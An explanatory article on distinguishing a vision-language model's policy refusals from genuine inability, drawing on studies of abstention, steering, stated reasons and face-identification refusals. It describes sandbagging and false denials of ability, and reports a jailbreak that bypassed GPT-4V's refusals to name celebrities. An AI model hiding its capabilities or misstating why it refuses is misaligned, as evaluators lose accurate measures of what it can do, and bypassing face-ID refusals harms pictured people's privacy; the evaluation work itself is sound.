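# Refusal or inability: how to tell why a multimodal model declines to describe an image

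## What can it mean when a model says it cannot describe an image?

A vision-language model (VLM) is an AI model that takes images and text as input and answers in text. People use VLMs to caption photographs, read scanned documents and answer questions about pictures. Sometimes a VLM asked to describe an image replies only with a sentence such as "I can't describe this image." This can mean that the model failed to make out what the image shows. It can also mean that training, an instruction or a filter kept it from answering, whether or not it could have described the image.

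The difference between refusal and inability matters most to people who test models. Testers who count every refusal as a failure may report that a model lacks an ability when it has the ability but declines to use it, while those who suspect a hidden ability behind every refusal may credit a model with abilities it lacks.

Abstention means any response that withholds an answer, whatever the cause. In *When Safety Overrides Vision*, Gupta and Chakraborty (2026) list typical wordings, such as "Not visible" and "Sorry, I am unable to answer". They gave three VLMs the same images and questions twice, once with a plain instruction and once with an added instruction to abstain whenever the answer was uncertain or not explicitly observable. Under the cautious instruction, the models declined many questions that they had answered under the plain one. Since the images were the same, a reply of "Not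 visible" did not show what the model could make out.

### How a vision-language model works

A typical VLM joins three parts. An image encoder cuts the picture into small patches and turns each patch into a vector, which is a list of numbers. A connector, usually called a projector, converts those vectors into the form that the language model uses for words. The language model then takes the converted patches and the words of the question as one sequence and writes the answer. Lee, O'Neill and colleagues (2026), in *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales*, describe such a system with a formula that, slightly simplified, reads

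$$p(a \mid x, q) = f\big(a \mid [P(E(x));\ \mathrm{emb}(q)]\big)$$

Here x is the image, q is the question, a is the answer, E is the encoder, P is the projector, f is the language model, and emb(q) is the words of the question in vector form. In their main system, the encoder has about 400 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), the projector has 50 million, and the language model has 743 billion.

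Because so much of the system is a language model, it can often answer a question about a picture without the picture. Lee and colleagues measured this with a no-image control, asking the same questions with the images removed. On MMMU-Pro, a test of multiple-choice questions about images, their system scored 56.8% with the images and 42.3% without them, while random guessing would score 12.2%. A correct answer is therefore weak evidence that the system saw the image until someone has run the control.

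Developers usually train the joined system in two stages, as *Visual Representation Alignment for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) describes. They first adjust only the projector, so that the language model can use its output. Then they adjust the projector and the language model together on examples of instructions about images, which is called visual instruction tuning.

A small amount of further training can teach a model when to decline. In *Knowing What Not to Answer*, Kim, Jang and Kim (2026) wrote questions that a model should decline or correct, and trained small VLMs on 1,300 examples, some of which deserved a plain answer. One of these models, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, handled 29% of the simple test questions properly before this training and 91% afterwards. A developer can therefore train a model to decline without changing what it can make out in an image.

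### From seeing to saying

To answer "Which county is this in?" about a photograph of Stonehenge, a VLM has to register the relevant detail in the picture, recognise the monument, recall that it is in Wiltshire, and put that fact into words. The model may say "I can't" when any of these steps fails.

The encoder has to register the detail. If the stones are a grey smudge on the horizon, the patches may not carry enough information. Lee and colleagues found that heavy noise cut one of their systems' accuracy on MMMU-Pro by about 21 points, roughly as much as the images had added. An accurate refusal here would be "the image is too unclear to tell".

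Even when an image is clear, the model may not recognize what it shows. It may detect upright stones with slabs across the top but not recognize them as Stonehenge, just as a visitor from another continent might not. It could then describe the scene well and fail only to name the monument.

A model can recognise the object in an image and know a fact about it, yet fail to recall that fact when only the image identifies the object. In *Can VLMs Recall Factual Associations From Visual References?*, Ashok, Chaubey and colleagues (2025) tested seven models from families dating to 2023. They kept only questions where the model could identify the pictured object and also answered correctly when the question named it. They discarded any question the model could answer from an uninformative image such as random pixels. On the remaining questions, the models averaged about 85% when the text named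 the object and 42% when only the picture identified it.

In *Too Late to Recall*, Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025) suggest why a vision-language model (VLM) may fail to recall facts about something it recognizes in an image. A language model looks up facts about a named thing in its early layers, the first stages of its computation. In the weaker VLMs, recognition from an image is complete only in the middle layers, too late for this lookup. Of the 14 VLMs they compared with text-only counterparts, 11 recalled facts less accurately from images, though some of the gaps were small and Gemma-3-27B showed none. Asking for step-by-step reasoning helped most of them, plausibly because the written reasoning puts the object's name into the text. Pixtral-Large's accuracy, for example, rose from 56% to 71%. This suggests that a model's ability to recall a fact from an image can depend on whether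 it reasons in writing first.

A policy would normally act at the last step, when the model puts its description into words, but a model can also fail there for other reasons. *Modal Aphasia* (2025) describes models that can draw a concept accurately from memory but cannot put the same concept into words. Lee and colleagues found a simpler failure in a system they had trained only on single images. When a question came with several images, 44.5% of the responses contained no answer that the scoring program could read, compared with 1.7% when the images were left out. A careless scorer could easily count those responses as refusals.

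A tester can look for the step that failed by supplying the correct results of the earlier steps. *Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026) distinguishes a model's natural capability, its success rate with no help, from its intrinsic capability, its success rate when the tester provides the correct results of the steps that a task depends on. For the photograph, the tester would add "This is Stonehenge" to the question. If the model now answers "Wiltshire", it can recall the fact from the name, and its problem is in recognising the stones or linking the picture to the fact. This test does not distinguish inability from refusal, because a model with a rule against identifying places from photographs would also fail to answer at first and then answer correctly once the tester had named the place.

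When one of these steps fails, models often guess instead of refusing. When Kim and colleagues asked about details hidden by blur, poor light or an obstruction, GPT-5 acknowledged the problem in 58% of the simple cases and Qwen2.5-VL-3B did so in 32%.

### Where a refusal comes from

The four steps all take place inside the model, but some refusals begin outside it. A company that offers a VLM as a service may filter the prompts sent to the model, the responses it produces, or both. According to *Process blocked responses*, in Google's documentation for its Gemini models, if a filter stops a prompt before it reaches the model, the programmer receives a reason for the block and no candidate answer. If a filter stops a finished response, the programmer receives a candidate with its content missing and a code for why generation stopped.

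*Handle streaming refusals*, from Claude's developer Anthropic, distinguishes three cases. When a classifier (a program that sorts content into categories) interrupts a response, the result carries the stop reason "refusal". Input that fails validation checks produces an error code. When the model itself declines, the refusal arrives as ordinary text. A classifier's refusal technically counts as a successful response, so a tester who checks only for errors will miss it, and one who saves only the text will find an empty or cut-off reply with no explanation.

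Such a filter is separate software, so no test on the model's weights (its trained parameters) can reveal anything about it. Google's *Safety and content filters* describes these filters as a barrier that does not directly influence the model's behaviour, and adds that a filter which blocks a response gives the model no feedback. A researcher can read the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while processing an input), retrain it or alter its computation, and the filter will still block the same content. Someone who downloads open weights and runs them at home does so without the company's filter, so the model may answer freely even when the company's service blocks the same request.

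The system prompt is a text that the operator places at the start of every conversation. Unlike the filter, it reaches the model and changes what it writes, but the operator can replace it in a minute without retraining the weights. It can also differ depending on how the user accesses the model. Anthropic's *System prompts* page explains that the published prompts apply to the company's apps and that updates to them do not apply to the programming interface (API). The same Claude model may therefore decline in the app and answer through the API.

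System prompts can also phrase a rule as a disability. Anthropic's *System Prompts* includes an old prompt for Claude 3.5 Haiku that instructs the model to respond "as if it is completely face blind" and not to explain why when it "cannot or will not" help.

If a model still refuses after the tester has removed the filter and the system prompt, it learned that refusal in training. In practice, instructions and training act together. In *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient*, Suresh, Dayal and colleagues (2026) tested models on questions that could not be answered from the images, and added an instruction to refuse when the image gave too little evidence. Refusals rose by 19 to 45 percentage points, depending on the model and the instruction's position in the prompt. The instruction added to each model's own learned tendency to decline.

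### Policy refusal, inability and their neighbours

A policy refusal happens because training, an instruction or a filter forbids the answer, whether or not the model could have given it. Inability means the model fails to give the right answer even when nothing discourages it from doing so. A model can be unable to answer correctly without refusing, like the models above that guessed.

A refusal is evidence-based when the image does not show enough to answer the question. If fog covers everything but the grass in a photo of a monument, "I can't tell what this monument is" is the best available answer, and a human would give it too. Suresh and colleagues, who sort refusals by the reason given in the response, warn that declining an unanswerable question does not prove that the model noticed the missing evidence. It may have declined for an unrelated reason.

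Kim and colleagues list five grounds for not complying, and most of them fit these definitions. Three are matters of evidence: a question may rest on a false premise ("Why is the tower leaning?", asked about a photograph of Stonehenge), ask for a detail that the photograph hides, or ask for something that no photograph could settle, such as whether two visitors are married. A request to book tickets is a plain case of inability, because a model that only writes text cannot book them. A request for help stealing a stone falls under safety, and declining it is a policy refusal.

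A false denial of ability is a model's statement that it lacks an ability it has. It often accompanies a policy refusal, but a policy refusal can be made without one, as in "I'm not permitted to identify this." The term doesn't imply intent to deceive, since the model may only be repeating a phrase from its training or system prompt.

Sandbagging is deliberate underperformance on a test by a model that could do better. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) defines it as a model concealing its true capabilities, with the danger that developers and auditors underestimate the harm it could do. Sandbagging can overlap with policy refusal. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) points out that the paper that coined the term "sandbagging" used a system prompt telling the model to answer wrongly whenever a correct answer might provide dangerous information. That model was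 following a policy, but by giving wrong answers instead of openly refusing. Unlike an open refusal, a sandbagged answer looks to a tester like an honest mistake.

Multiple-choice tests may help distinguish refusal from inability, an approach that *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) borrows from clinical psychology. A person who does not know the answers to four-option questions will get about 25% right, so someone who scores reliably below that must have some knowledge of which answers to avoid. A score of 25% does not prove inability, however, because a model that hides its ability by picking at random will score the same. Small models told to underperform did not show the below-chance pattern. They favoured particular answer positions instead of avoiding the correct answers.

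### Able, with what access and how much effort?

These definitions depend on the phrase "could have", whose meaning philosophers have noticed is not straightforward. In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, Harding and Sharadin ask what it means to say that a model can do something. The study of language and mind has long distinguished competence, the underlying capacity, from performance, which is what that capacity produces on one occasion under particular constraints. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a child who fails a psychological test because she does not understand the wording of the question. Similarly, a model may fail because of the prompt format or a limit on the length of its answer.

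Testers can observe a model's competence only through its performance, which depends on what access they have and how much elicitation they use. Elicitation means techniques meant to bring out a model's best performance. A person using an app can reword the question. Some programming interfaces also allow prefilling, which means writing the first words of the model's reply so that it must continue from them. Only someone who has the weights can freely retrain the model and inspect or change its activations. A claim that a model cannot name a landmark is therefore incomplete unless it includes what the testers tried.

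Heavy elicitation may create the ability it was supposed to uncover. Lee and colleagues trained only the projector of their system, not the encoder or language model, on 1,000 examples of matching points between pictures, and accuracy on new examples rose from 19% to 64%. Whether the system already had the ability depends partly on how ability is defined. No policy had forbidden those answers, so a tester who saw the same jump in a model that refused could not immediately attribute it to a lifted refusal. To avoid this problem, researchers build password-locked models, which they train to hide an ability unless the prompt contains a set phrase. They can use the phrase to confirm that the ability is there, then check whether a given technique elicits it without the phrase.

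A model can also be partly able and partly unwilling. Suppose a VLM would name 60 of 100 landmarks correctly if it always tried, but it declines half of the photographs at random. It will score about 30. Removing the refusals should bring the score to about 60, and a tester who expected 100 would wrongly conclude that some ability was still hidden. Refusals are probably not random, though. If the model mostly declines the hard photographs, it might get 45 right out of the 50 it attempts, and that 90% accuracy would overstate its ability on the full set.

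Five kinds of test are meant to distinguish refusal from inability. Rewording changes the phrasing of the question but keeps the same image. Prefilling forces the reply to begin as an answer. Fine-tuning trains the model further, here on a few examples of answering where it used to refuse. Probing trains a small classifier, called a probe, to read a piece of information from the model's activations. Steering changes those activations while the model runs, here by adding or subtracting the refusal direction, which is the average difference between the activations when the model refuses and when it answers.

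The table shows what each explanation predicts for a clear photograph of a landmark, assuming no filter is responsible. "Can't" means the model fails to recognise the landmark. A model that is partly able and partly unwilling should give results between those in the columns.

| Test | If the model can't | If the model won't |
|---|---|---|
| Rewording | New wordings bring more refusals or wrong guesses | Some wordings bring the correct name |
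| Prefilling | The reply continues with a guess no better than in the no-image control | The reply continues with the correct name, and removing the image spoils it |
| Fine-tuning | Accuracy rises slowly and mainly for landmarks in the training examples | Accuracy jumps after a few examples, also for landmarks outside them |
| Probing | The probe does no better than chance at identifying the landmark | The probe identifies the landmark even when the model refuses |
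| Steering away from refusal | Refusals give way to wrong or vague answers | Refusals give way to correct answers |

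## Does the reason a model gives for refusing reveal the real one?

The easiest way to find out why a model refused is to read its reply, which requires no access to the weights and no second question. "The photograph is too blurred" points to missing evidence, "I can't recognise buildings" to inability, and "I'm not permitted to name places" to a policy. This method works only if the stated reason caused the refusal.

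Classifying the reason a model gives for refusing is easier than finding out whether it is the real one. *Cannot or Should Not?* (von Recum, Schnabl and colleagues, 2024) divides language models' refusals into 16 categories, some for things a model cannot do and others for things it should not do. A refusal that cites both inability and policy can be labeled with both. For *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), Li, Wang and colleagues sent 200 harmful text requests to each of 16 models and recorded whether each refusal cited ethics, the model's rules, a lack of ability or no reason at all. Two people who independently coded a sample of 100 replies agreed on the reason every time. A GPT-5.5 judge matched the final human label for 72 of the 77 refusals in that sample.

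People and software can therefore agree on what a reply states, but the statement may still be false. Li and colleagues also found that replies often don't match their stated intent, for example by declining in one line and then supplying the answer. They coded what each reply did and ignored the stated intent.

### Same image, same question, different instruction

Suresh and colleagues tested how stable stated reasons are when the image and question stay the same. They used 900 questions about 176 images from MoHoBench, a benchmark of questions that cannot be answered from their images. Of the questions, 305 were subjective or philosophical, 222 depended on missing context, 188 rested on a false premise and 185 described their subject too vaguely.

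Three small open models (InternVL3-2B, InternVL3-8B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B) answered every question under seven conditions. One condition added nothing to the question. The other six added one of three instructions, either before or after the question:

- an evidence instruction, to refuse if the image gives too little evidence or the answer is uncertain;
- a safety instruction, to refuse details of anything harmful and answer harmless requests normally;
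- a general instruction, to refuse if the request "should not be answered", with no hint as to why.

All three instructions also asked for an explanation. Another model, Qwen3.5, then labelled each reply as an attempted answer, an evidence-based refusal, a safety refusal or a generic refusal, meaning one that clearly cites neither evidence nor safety. It separately flagged replies that mixed refusal language with an attempt to answer.

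Without an added instruction, the models refused 13.9%, 26.6% and 34.7% of the questions. Between 29% and 38% of those refusals were generic, so the models often gave no reason for refusing. The evidence and general instructions raised the refusal rate in all 12 comparisons, by 18.4 to 45.2 percentage points. The safety instruction changed it by −2.3 to +13.2 points.

The table shows how InternVL3-2B's 900 replies divided when the instruction came before the question.

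| Instruction | Attempted answer | Refusal citing evidence | Refusal citing safety | Generic refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 775 | 77 | 0 | 48 |
| Evidence | 532 | 285 | 0 | 83 |
| Safety | 656 | 144 | 12 | 88 |
| General | 402 | 336 | 0 | 162 |

Every question was harmless, so the safety instruction gave the model no grounds to refuse any of them. But its refusals rose from 125 to 244, and only 12 of the 244 mentioned safety. Refusals that cited missing evidence almost doubled. Someone reading only those replies would have blamed the images and had no reason to suspect the safety instruction. The stated reason was accurate, because the images did lack the answers, but it did not explain why the model now refused questions it had previously answered. The instruction affected the larger models less. InternVL3-8B gave more generic refusals under the same instruction, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B's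 refusal rate hardly changed.

Moving an instruction from before the question to after it also changed the type of response for 20.9 to 32.1% of questions, depending on the model and instruction. When the evidence instruction came after the question, the two InternVL models refused less often, by 7.6 and 8.1 points, while Qwen2.5-VL-7B refused 14.9 points more often.

Most of those changes were between answering and refusing, which occurred on 13.7 to 23.6% of questions. In the rest, the model refused both times but its stated reason changed. For example, Qwen2.5-VL-7B refused 546 questions wherever the evidence instruction was placed, and the type of refusal differed for 77 of them (14%). The share was highest for InternVL3-2B under the safety instruction, at 46 of 140 (33%). Usually one reply cited the evidence and the other gave no clear reason, so the model more often omitted a reason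 than contradicted itself.

Much of this doesn't show up in overall refusal rates. When the safety instruction came before the question, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's refusal rate fell by only 1.6 points, but 21.8% of its replies changed type. Some questions went from answered to refused and others from refused to answered, and these changes nearly cancelled out.

### Producing refusals by training and by steering

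Suresh and colleagues also trained the models to refuse unanswerable questions, using 10,000 examples and four methods. One method, supervised fine-tuning, teaches a model to imitate sample replies. The other three, DPO, ORPO and SimPO, teach it to favour better replies over worse ones.

After supervised fine-tuning or ORPO, the models refused 83.9 to 94.9% of the test questions with no added instruction, and nearly all of those refusals gave missing evidence as the reason. InternVL3-2B gave that reason in 77 of its 125 refusals before training and in all 789 after supervised fine-tuning.

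The researchers had no matching set of questions that the images could answer, so we can't tell whether the models had learned to detect when an image lacks the answer or would also report missing evidence when the evidence is there. The models had not started refusing everything, because every trained version still described all 176 images on request. Their accuracy on MMMU, a general test of questions about images, changed by at most 2.15 points, which was within the margin of error.

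Training also produced more replies that both refused and attempted an answer. For InternVL3-2B, these mixed replies made up as much as 33.2% of the total after ORPO and 30.8% after supervised fine-tuning. Such a reply might be "The photograph doesn't show when people raised these stones, but it was probably around 2500 BC." A scorer who reads only the first clause would record a refusal for lack of evidence and miss the answer.

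In their last experiment, the researchers steered the models towards refusal. They took 5,000 of the training questions, separated those that the unmodified model refused from those it answered, and computed the refusal direction from the two sets:

$$v = \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{i \in R} h_i \;-\; \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{i \in A} h_i$$

Here R is the set of refused questions, A is the set of answered ones, and h_i is the vector of activations at one chosen layer when the model reaches the end of question i. The two sets had the same mix of question categories, so that v would not simply reflect the difference between, say, false premises and philosophy. While the model processed a test question and wrote its reply, the researchers added v at that layer, scaled to a fixed strength α:

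$$h' = h + \alpha\,\frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert}$$

This raised the refusal rate in all 21 combinations of model and condition, by 1.1 to 15.1 points. Adding any large vector might disturb a model enough to make it refuse, so the researchers tried two controls at the same layer and strength: a random direction, and one computed by the same subtraction after shuffling the "refused" and "answered" labels within each category. Neither produced a reliable increase, and the real direction gave refusal rates 4.9 to 11.9 points higher than the controls. The comparison is sound but narrow, because the researchers made only one control direction of each kind per model and tested them under two of the seven conditions.

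The researchers added the same vector for every question. Among the questions that a model answered without the vector but refused with it, 42.6 to 81.6% drew a reply that cited missing evidence in the image. The vector caused these refusals, but the replies attributed them to the image. A more charitable reading is that the models had already detected that the evidence was insufficient, and the vector only made them more likely to report it. The experiment can't distinguish between these readings because every test question lacked an answer in its image.

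### Refusals when the image is missing

A tester who removes the image knows that a truthful refusal should mention the missing image. *OneScene-Bench* (Suhas, Das and colleagues, 2026) has 1,300 questions about pairs of photographs that show one scene from two viewpoints. They include how many objects of a certain kind the scene contains, whether the two views are consistent, and which of two objects is closer to a third. In a control without the images, the researchers counted a reply as a refusal only if it explicitly stated that the model could not answer without seeing them.

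Qwen3-VL-32B, InternVL3.5-38B and LLaVA-OneVision-2-8B refused no questions. Gemma-4-31B refused 293 of the 300 spatial questions and all 300 consistency questions, but only 21 of the 700 counting questions. The photographs were missing in every case, so something else must explain why Gemma's refusals varied by question type, possibly the wording of the prompts. All three prompts demanded an answer in a fixed format, but only the counting prompt also ruled out any explanation, including that the images were missing. The researchers did not test whether the wording caused the difference.

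The models that never refused sometimes scored well even without the photographs. Qwen3-VL-32B got 63.7% of the spatial questions right without them, compared with 85.3% with them. LLaVA-OneVision-2-8B scored 50% on consistency with or without the photographs, because it answered "yes" every time. The lack of a refusal is therefore not evidence that a model saw an image.

The strongest commercial models of early 2026 behaved in much the same way. *MIRAGE* (2026) asked models questions about images it had not supplied and measured how often they answered without expressing doubt or mentioning the missing image. When the prompt included the extra instructions common in evaluations, most models did so 90 to 100% of the time.

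Some replies are empty, so they give no reason. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) tested five commercial and open models on 4,751 questions, with and without the images. GPT-5.5 returned an empty reply to 79% of the questions without the images and 38% with them. An empty reply might be a refusal, but the study also capped reply length, which cut off long answers and may account for some of the blanks.

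### False denials of vision

A tester should check what a model received before concluding that it falsely denied being able to see images. *Benchmarking ChatGPT-4 on a radiation oncology in-training exam* describes a 2023 test in which ChatGPT-4 received a web link to a medical image and replied that, as a language model, it could not view images. The paper treats this reply as a sign that the model could not analyse medical images. But the model had received only a link, so the reply may well have been accurate.

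Two studies from 2024 provide clearer examples, both from a vision version of GPT-4 that has long since been superseded. *Evaluating multimodal AI in medical diagnostics* tested it on 945 cases from the image quiz of the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The model answered 718 (76%). It replied to others that it could not provide medical diagnoses or interpret medical images, although it had done so for hundreds of similar cases. Anthropic's Claude 3 models and all the open models in the study answered every case.

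That denial was false as a general statement, but it may have been related to ability, because the model was more likely to answer the cases that human participants found easier. If it declined mainly when it was unsure, its stated inability exaggerated a real limitation. If a rule against medical advice caused the refusals instead, the link with difficulty would need another explanation.

The second study, *Assessing GPT-4 multimodal performance in radiological image analysis*, also measured accuracy. It tested whether the model could name the type of scan (such as X-ray or ultrasound), the part of the body and the disease shown in 230 images. The model didn't name the type of scan in nine cases, replying that it was "unable to provide diagnoses or interpret medical images" or simply "unknown". It named the type correctly in all the other 221, so inability is an unlikely explanation for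 those nine replies. The same reply is harder to interpret when it concerns the part of the body, because the model was correct for only 61% of the ultrasound images for which it gave an answer.

The researchers excluded the nine cases and got an accuracy of 100%, but counting them as errors gives 96%. The difference is small here only because the model seldom refused.

More recent models can produce similar statements. In *JMed48k* (2026), a test built from Japanese medical licensing exams, models from the GPT-5 family sometimes left the answer blank and explained that the attached figure had not been provided. The researchers made the models guess on the questions they had refused, and concluded from the results that the refusals reflected genuine uncertainty. Even if the models were uncertain, their explanation could still be false, and a tester can check it by looking for the figure in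 the request sent to the model.

A stock phrase is even less informative. *VisionTrap* (2025) tested the model PaliGemma on surreal images paired with unanswerable questions. PaliGemma gave the same reply to most of the 500 questions: "Sorry, as a base VLM I am not trained to answer this question." The model may never have learned to answer such questions, or it may have learned to produce this sentence in response to them. Because the reply did not vary with the question, it could not help distinguish these causes.

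### Asking the model to explain itself

If a refusal gives no useful reason, a tester can ask for one. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) did this in *MMPB* after testing how well 23 VLMs handle questions about the people, pets and belongings in a user's life. Each model first received photographs or a description of, for example, a person with a placeholder name, and then had to answer questions such as whether that person appeared in a new picture.

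Many of the commercial models avoided the questions about people. The most evasive model dodged 2,237 of 7,501 such questions, or about 30%. The wording of the evasions varied. GPT-4o typically replied "Unknown", InternVL2.5-78B wrote that it could not identify or recognise people in images, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote that it "cannot and should not" name features of the person. The researchers counted evasions by searching for familiar phrases like these, so they missed many from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which tended to describe the visible scene without addressing the question.

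They then asked GPT-4o why it had answered "Unknown". The main reason given in its answer was "explicit safety constraints", not a lack of capability. The answer cited European law, training that penalises confirming someone's identity, and filters on the output. It also stated that the model would reply "Unknown" even when it had internally recognised a strong resemblance.

This may be right, but GPT-4o's explanation is weak evidence for it. GPT-4o wrote the explanation afterwards, and a language model's account of an earlier reply is not guaranteed to match the computation that produced that reply. Most of the explanation is about vision-language models in general, and a model could have assembled it from public documents even if it were unable to match two photographs of the same face. GPT-4o also could not observe whether an outside filter was involved.

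The explanation also lists Gemini among the models trained to avoid recognising people, but in the test the Gemini models were the only commercial ones that did not give evasive replies. It adds that the model may sometimes lack confidence because of the angle or the lighting, so it fits a refusal from policy and a refusal from inability equally well.

The accuracy figures in *MMPB* are more useful than the self-explanation. Without any preceding conversation, the commercial models recognised people less accurately than the open models did (68.9% against 74.3%), but they did better with animals (73.4% against 69.2%) and objects (79.1% against 75.7%). A general weakness at matching pictures would have lowered all three scores, whereas a rule about people would lower only the first. The pattern is only suggestive, because the commercial models varied widely and were also slightly behind on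 fictional characters. Still, it comes from what the models did with the pictures, so it doesn't depend on whether they can explain their own behaviour correctly.

### How to get more out of a stated reason

Stated reasons still have some value. They are easy to collect, and a tester can record one for every refusal in a large evaluation, even for commercial models whose weights are unavailable. They become much more informative when the tester changes one thing about an item and compares the two replies.

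Comparing a model's replies with and without the images can show whether its stated reason for refusing is the real one. Without the photographs, Gemma-4-31B refused 293 of the 300 spatial questions in *OneScene-Bench*, citing a lack of visual information. With the photographs, it answered 86.3% of the same questions correctly, so it refused at most 41. This drop is good evidence that the stated reason was the real one, which no single reply could have shown.

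The same approach works for other stated reasons. If a model replies that a photograph of Stonehenge is too blurred to identify, the tester can send a sharp copy. A correct answer would support the stated reason. If the model instead replies that it doesn't identify places, blur was at best part of the explanation. The instructions must stay exactly the same, including their position in the prompt, because changing them may also change the stated reason, as Suresh and colleagues showed.

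An unusual reason for refusing can be informative even when it is wrong. In the experiment, the three models cited safety in 53 of 5,400 replies under the safety instruction and in none of the 13,500 without it. No question was unsafe, so the stated reason was wrong all 53 times. But anyone who saw one of those replies could have correctly inferred that the prompt contained something about harm. They could not have ruled out a safety instruction just because a refusal didn't mention safety, since the great majority of refusals under that instruction didn't.

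Reasoning written before the reply deserves more weight than an explanation requested afterwards. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi, 2025) studied four open models that write out their reasoning before they answer. When the researchers held the reasoning fixed, the outcome varied much less between refusing and complying, so the reasoning does influence the decision. But in models trained to imitate another model's reasoning, small differences in the opening sentence could settle whether the model refused, so the influence doesn't necessarily come from the argument.

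Finally, a tester can score the decision and the reason separately. *Visual Abstention in Unified Multimodal Models* (2026) gave models visual tasks, some of them impossible, and had a judge read the models' reasoning. The judge recorded whether the reasoning concluded that the task was impossible, and then whether the reason it gave was correct. A model that rightly declined for the wrong reason got credit only for its conclusion. A single refusal score would not have distinguished it from a model that had understood the problem.

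## What has face identification shown about refusal and inability?

There is good evidence that both refusal and inability keep models from naming people in photographs. OpenAI trained a model to refuse the task and published figures on the refusals. Other researchers found a model that tries to name famous people and gets most of them wrong. Both kinds of model score badly on a test that counts refusals as errors, and they sometimes give the same reply, that they don't know who the person is.

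### A score of zero that guessing would beat

GPT-4V was the version of GPT-4 that accepted images. OpenAI's *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023), the safety document released with it, lists requests about people that the model was meant to refuse. They include questions about who someone in a photograph is, whether two photographs show the same person, and what a person's age, race or similar traits are.

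OpenAI tested whether the model could identify people in photographs of celebrities, members of Congress and its own employees, who stood in for private individuals. It reported that it could steer the model to refuse these requests more than 98% of the time and reduce its accuracy to 0%.

Someone who saw only the 0% might conclude that GPT-4V could not recognise faces. But OpenAI's accuracy tests asked the model to choose among five options, so blind guessing would have scored about 20%. Refusals explain the result much better. If a model refuses a share r of the questions and gets a share a of the others right, its measured accuracy A is

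$$A = (1 - r)\,a$$

If both figures come from the same kind of request, an r above 0.98 keeps A below 2% even if the model is right every time it answers. The 0% therefore measures how well the refusal training worked and tells us almost nothing about what GPT-4V could recognise. OpenAI presented it that way, and charted the model's ability separately in an appendix. In those tests, GPT-4V had to pick a person out of several pictures after seeing a reference image, or name prominent celebrities and politicians from a single photograph.

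Outside researchers also saw the ability directly. In *The Dawn of LMMs* (2023), GPT-4V named Joe Biden and Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker NVIDIA, when asked who was in the picture. It also named all eight celebrities in a collage it was asked to describe. These examples don't establish a success rate, and the surroundings may have helped, since the answers also mention a G7 summit and an NVIDIA product. *Jailbreaking GPT-4V via Self-Adversarial Attacks with System Prompts* (2023) reports a test on 100 photographs of celebrities. GPT-4V named nobody when asked directly, but named about half of them once the researchers had bypassed its refusals. Guessing could not have produced that many correct names, so the model could recognise many of the people it had declined to name.

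The two papers got opposite results from a direct request, possibly because they used different versions of the model. OpenAI added refusal training between its early version and the one it launched.

OpenAI also trained the wording of some refusals. When a user asked for an unfounded conclusion about someone in a photograph, such as their personality type, the desired reply was "I'm sorry, I can't help with that." Its style evaluation counted only short refusals as correct, and the share of correct refusals to such questions rose from 7.5% to 50%. A model trained this way will often say "can't" without giving a reason, even when it is refusing because of a policy.

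### Blind users and questions about people

The refusals disadvantaged people who cannot see photographs themselves. Be My Eyes, which builds tools for visually impaired people, began testing a GPT-4V assistant with nearly 200 blind and low-vision users in March 2023. By September, 16,000 testers were requesting an average of 25,000 descriptions a day. According to OpenAI, testers repeatedly asked for descriptions of their own faces and the faces of people they met and people in social media posts.

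OpenAI responded by working on a way for the product to describe faces without naming anyone. It treated the missing descriptions as a question of what to permit, which suggests that it thought the model could provide them. The same testers also encountered errors that looser rules about faces would not have fixed. One reported that the assistant had confidently described a menu item that wasn't there, and Be My Eyes warned users not to rely on the assistant for reading prescriptions, checking for allergens or crossing the street.

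The rules also affected questions that had nothing to do with identity. *An Early Evaluation of GPT-4V(ision)* (2023) tested GPT-4V on 20 questions from GQA, a general test of questions about pictures. The model refused four, and the researchers blamed the refusals for its low score. It refused to say which side of a photograph "the male person" was on, but it told them where "the female pedestrian" was. Finding a man in a picture is no harder than finding a woman, so poor vision is an unlikely explanation. The researchers could not work out why the model refused some of these questions and answered others.

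### How a benchmark can record refusals as errors

*FaceXBench* (Narayan, VS and Patel, 2025) tested 28 models on 5,000 multiple-choice questions about faces. One question showed a photograph of the actress Alison Brie and gave four options for her name. GPT-4o replied, "I don't know who this person is," and the researchers scored the reply as wrong.

Their scoring program looked for an option letter at the start of the reply, then anywhere in the reply, and finally for text that matched one of the options. If it found none of these, it counted the reply as incorrect. The researchers considered substituting a random option or the most common correct one, but decided against it because the results could mislead when content moderation had stopped a model from responding. So they knew that refusals would count as errors.

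They also noticed that GPT-4o did surprisingly badly on questions about age, gender and race. When they examined its replies, they found that it had often refused to answer, which they attributed to its safety alignment. But their results tables don't separate refusals from wrong answers, so they don't show how many refusals there were.

GPT-4o got 84 of the 300 celebrity identification questions right (28%), so it refused at most 216. By the formula above, a model that guessed on every question would also be expected to score 28%. So would a model that refused 59% of the questions and did as well on the rest as the best open models did on the full set (about 69%), or one that refused 72% and got the rest right. Five graduate students, who had not been trained to withhold names, averaged only about 33% on the same questions, mainly because they didn't know many of the celebrities.

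GPT-4o's other scores help in choosing between these readings. The table shows the percentage of questions that GPT-4o and two open models answered correctly. "Matching" covers questions about sharp photographs that can be answered by comparing faces, such as how many different people appear in four pictures.

| Task | Random choice | GPT-4o | Qwen2-VL-72B | LLaVA-1.5-13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naming a celebrity | 29.0 | 28.0 | 68.7 | 54.3 |
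| Matching | 25.3 | 78.0 | 76.3 | 23.8 |
| Estimating race | 24.4 | 30.0 | 61.0 | 51.0 |
| Predicting gender | 25.6 | 70.2 | 80.2 | 48.0 |

GPT-4o was slightly better than Qwen2-VL-72B at matching faces but far worse at naming celebrities and estimating race. A general weakness with faces would have lowered its matching score too. OpenAI's 2023 list of requests to refuse included both identity and race.

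The Alison Brie question offered two women's names and two men's, so a model that could tell women from men, as GPT-4o usually could, could reach 50% on such questions without recognising anyone. If many of the questions had similar options, GPT-4o should have scored well above 28% if it had tried to answer them. Refusals are therefore the most likely reason for most of the shortfall, though this is an inference without a count of refusals.

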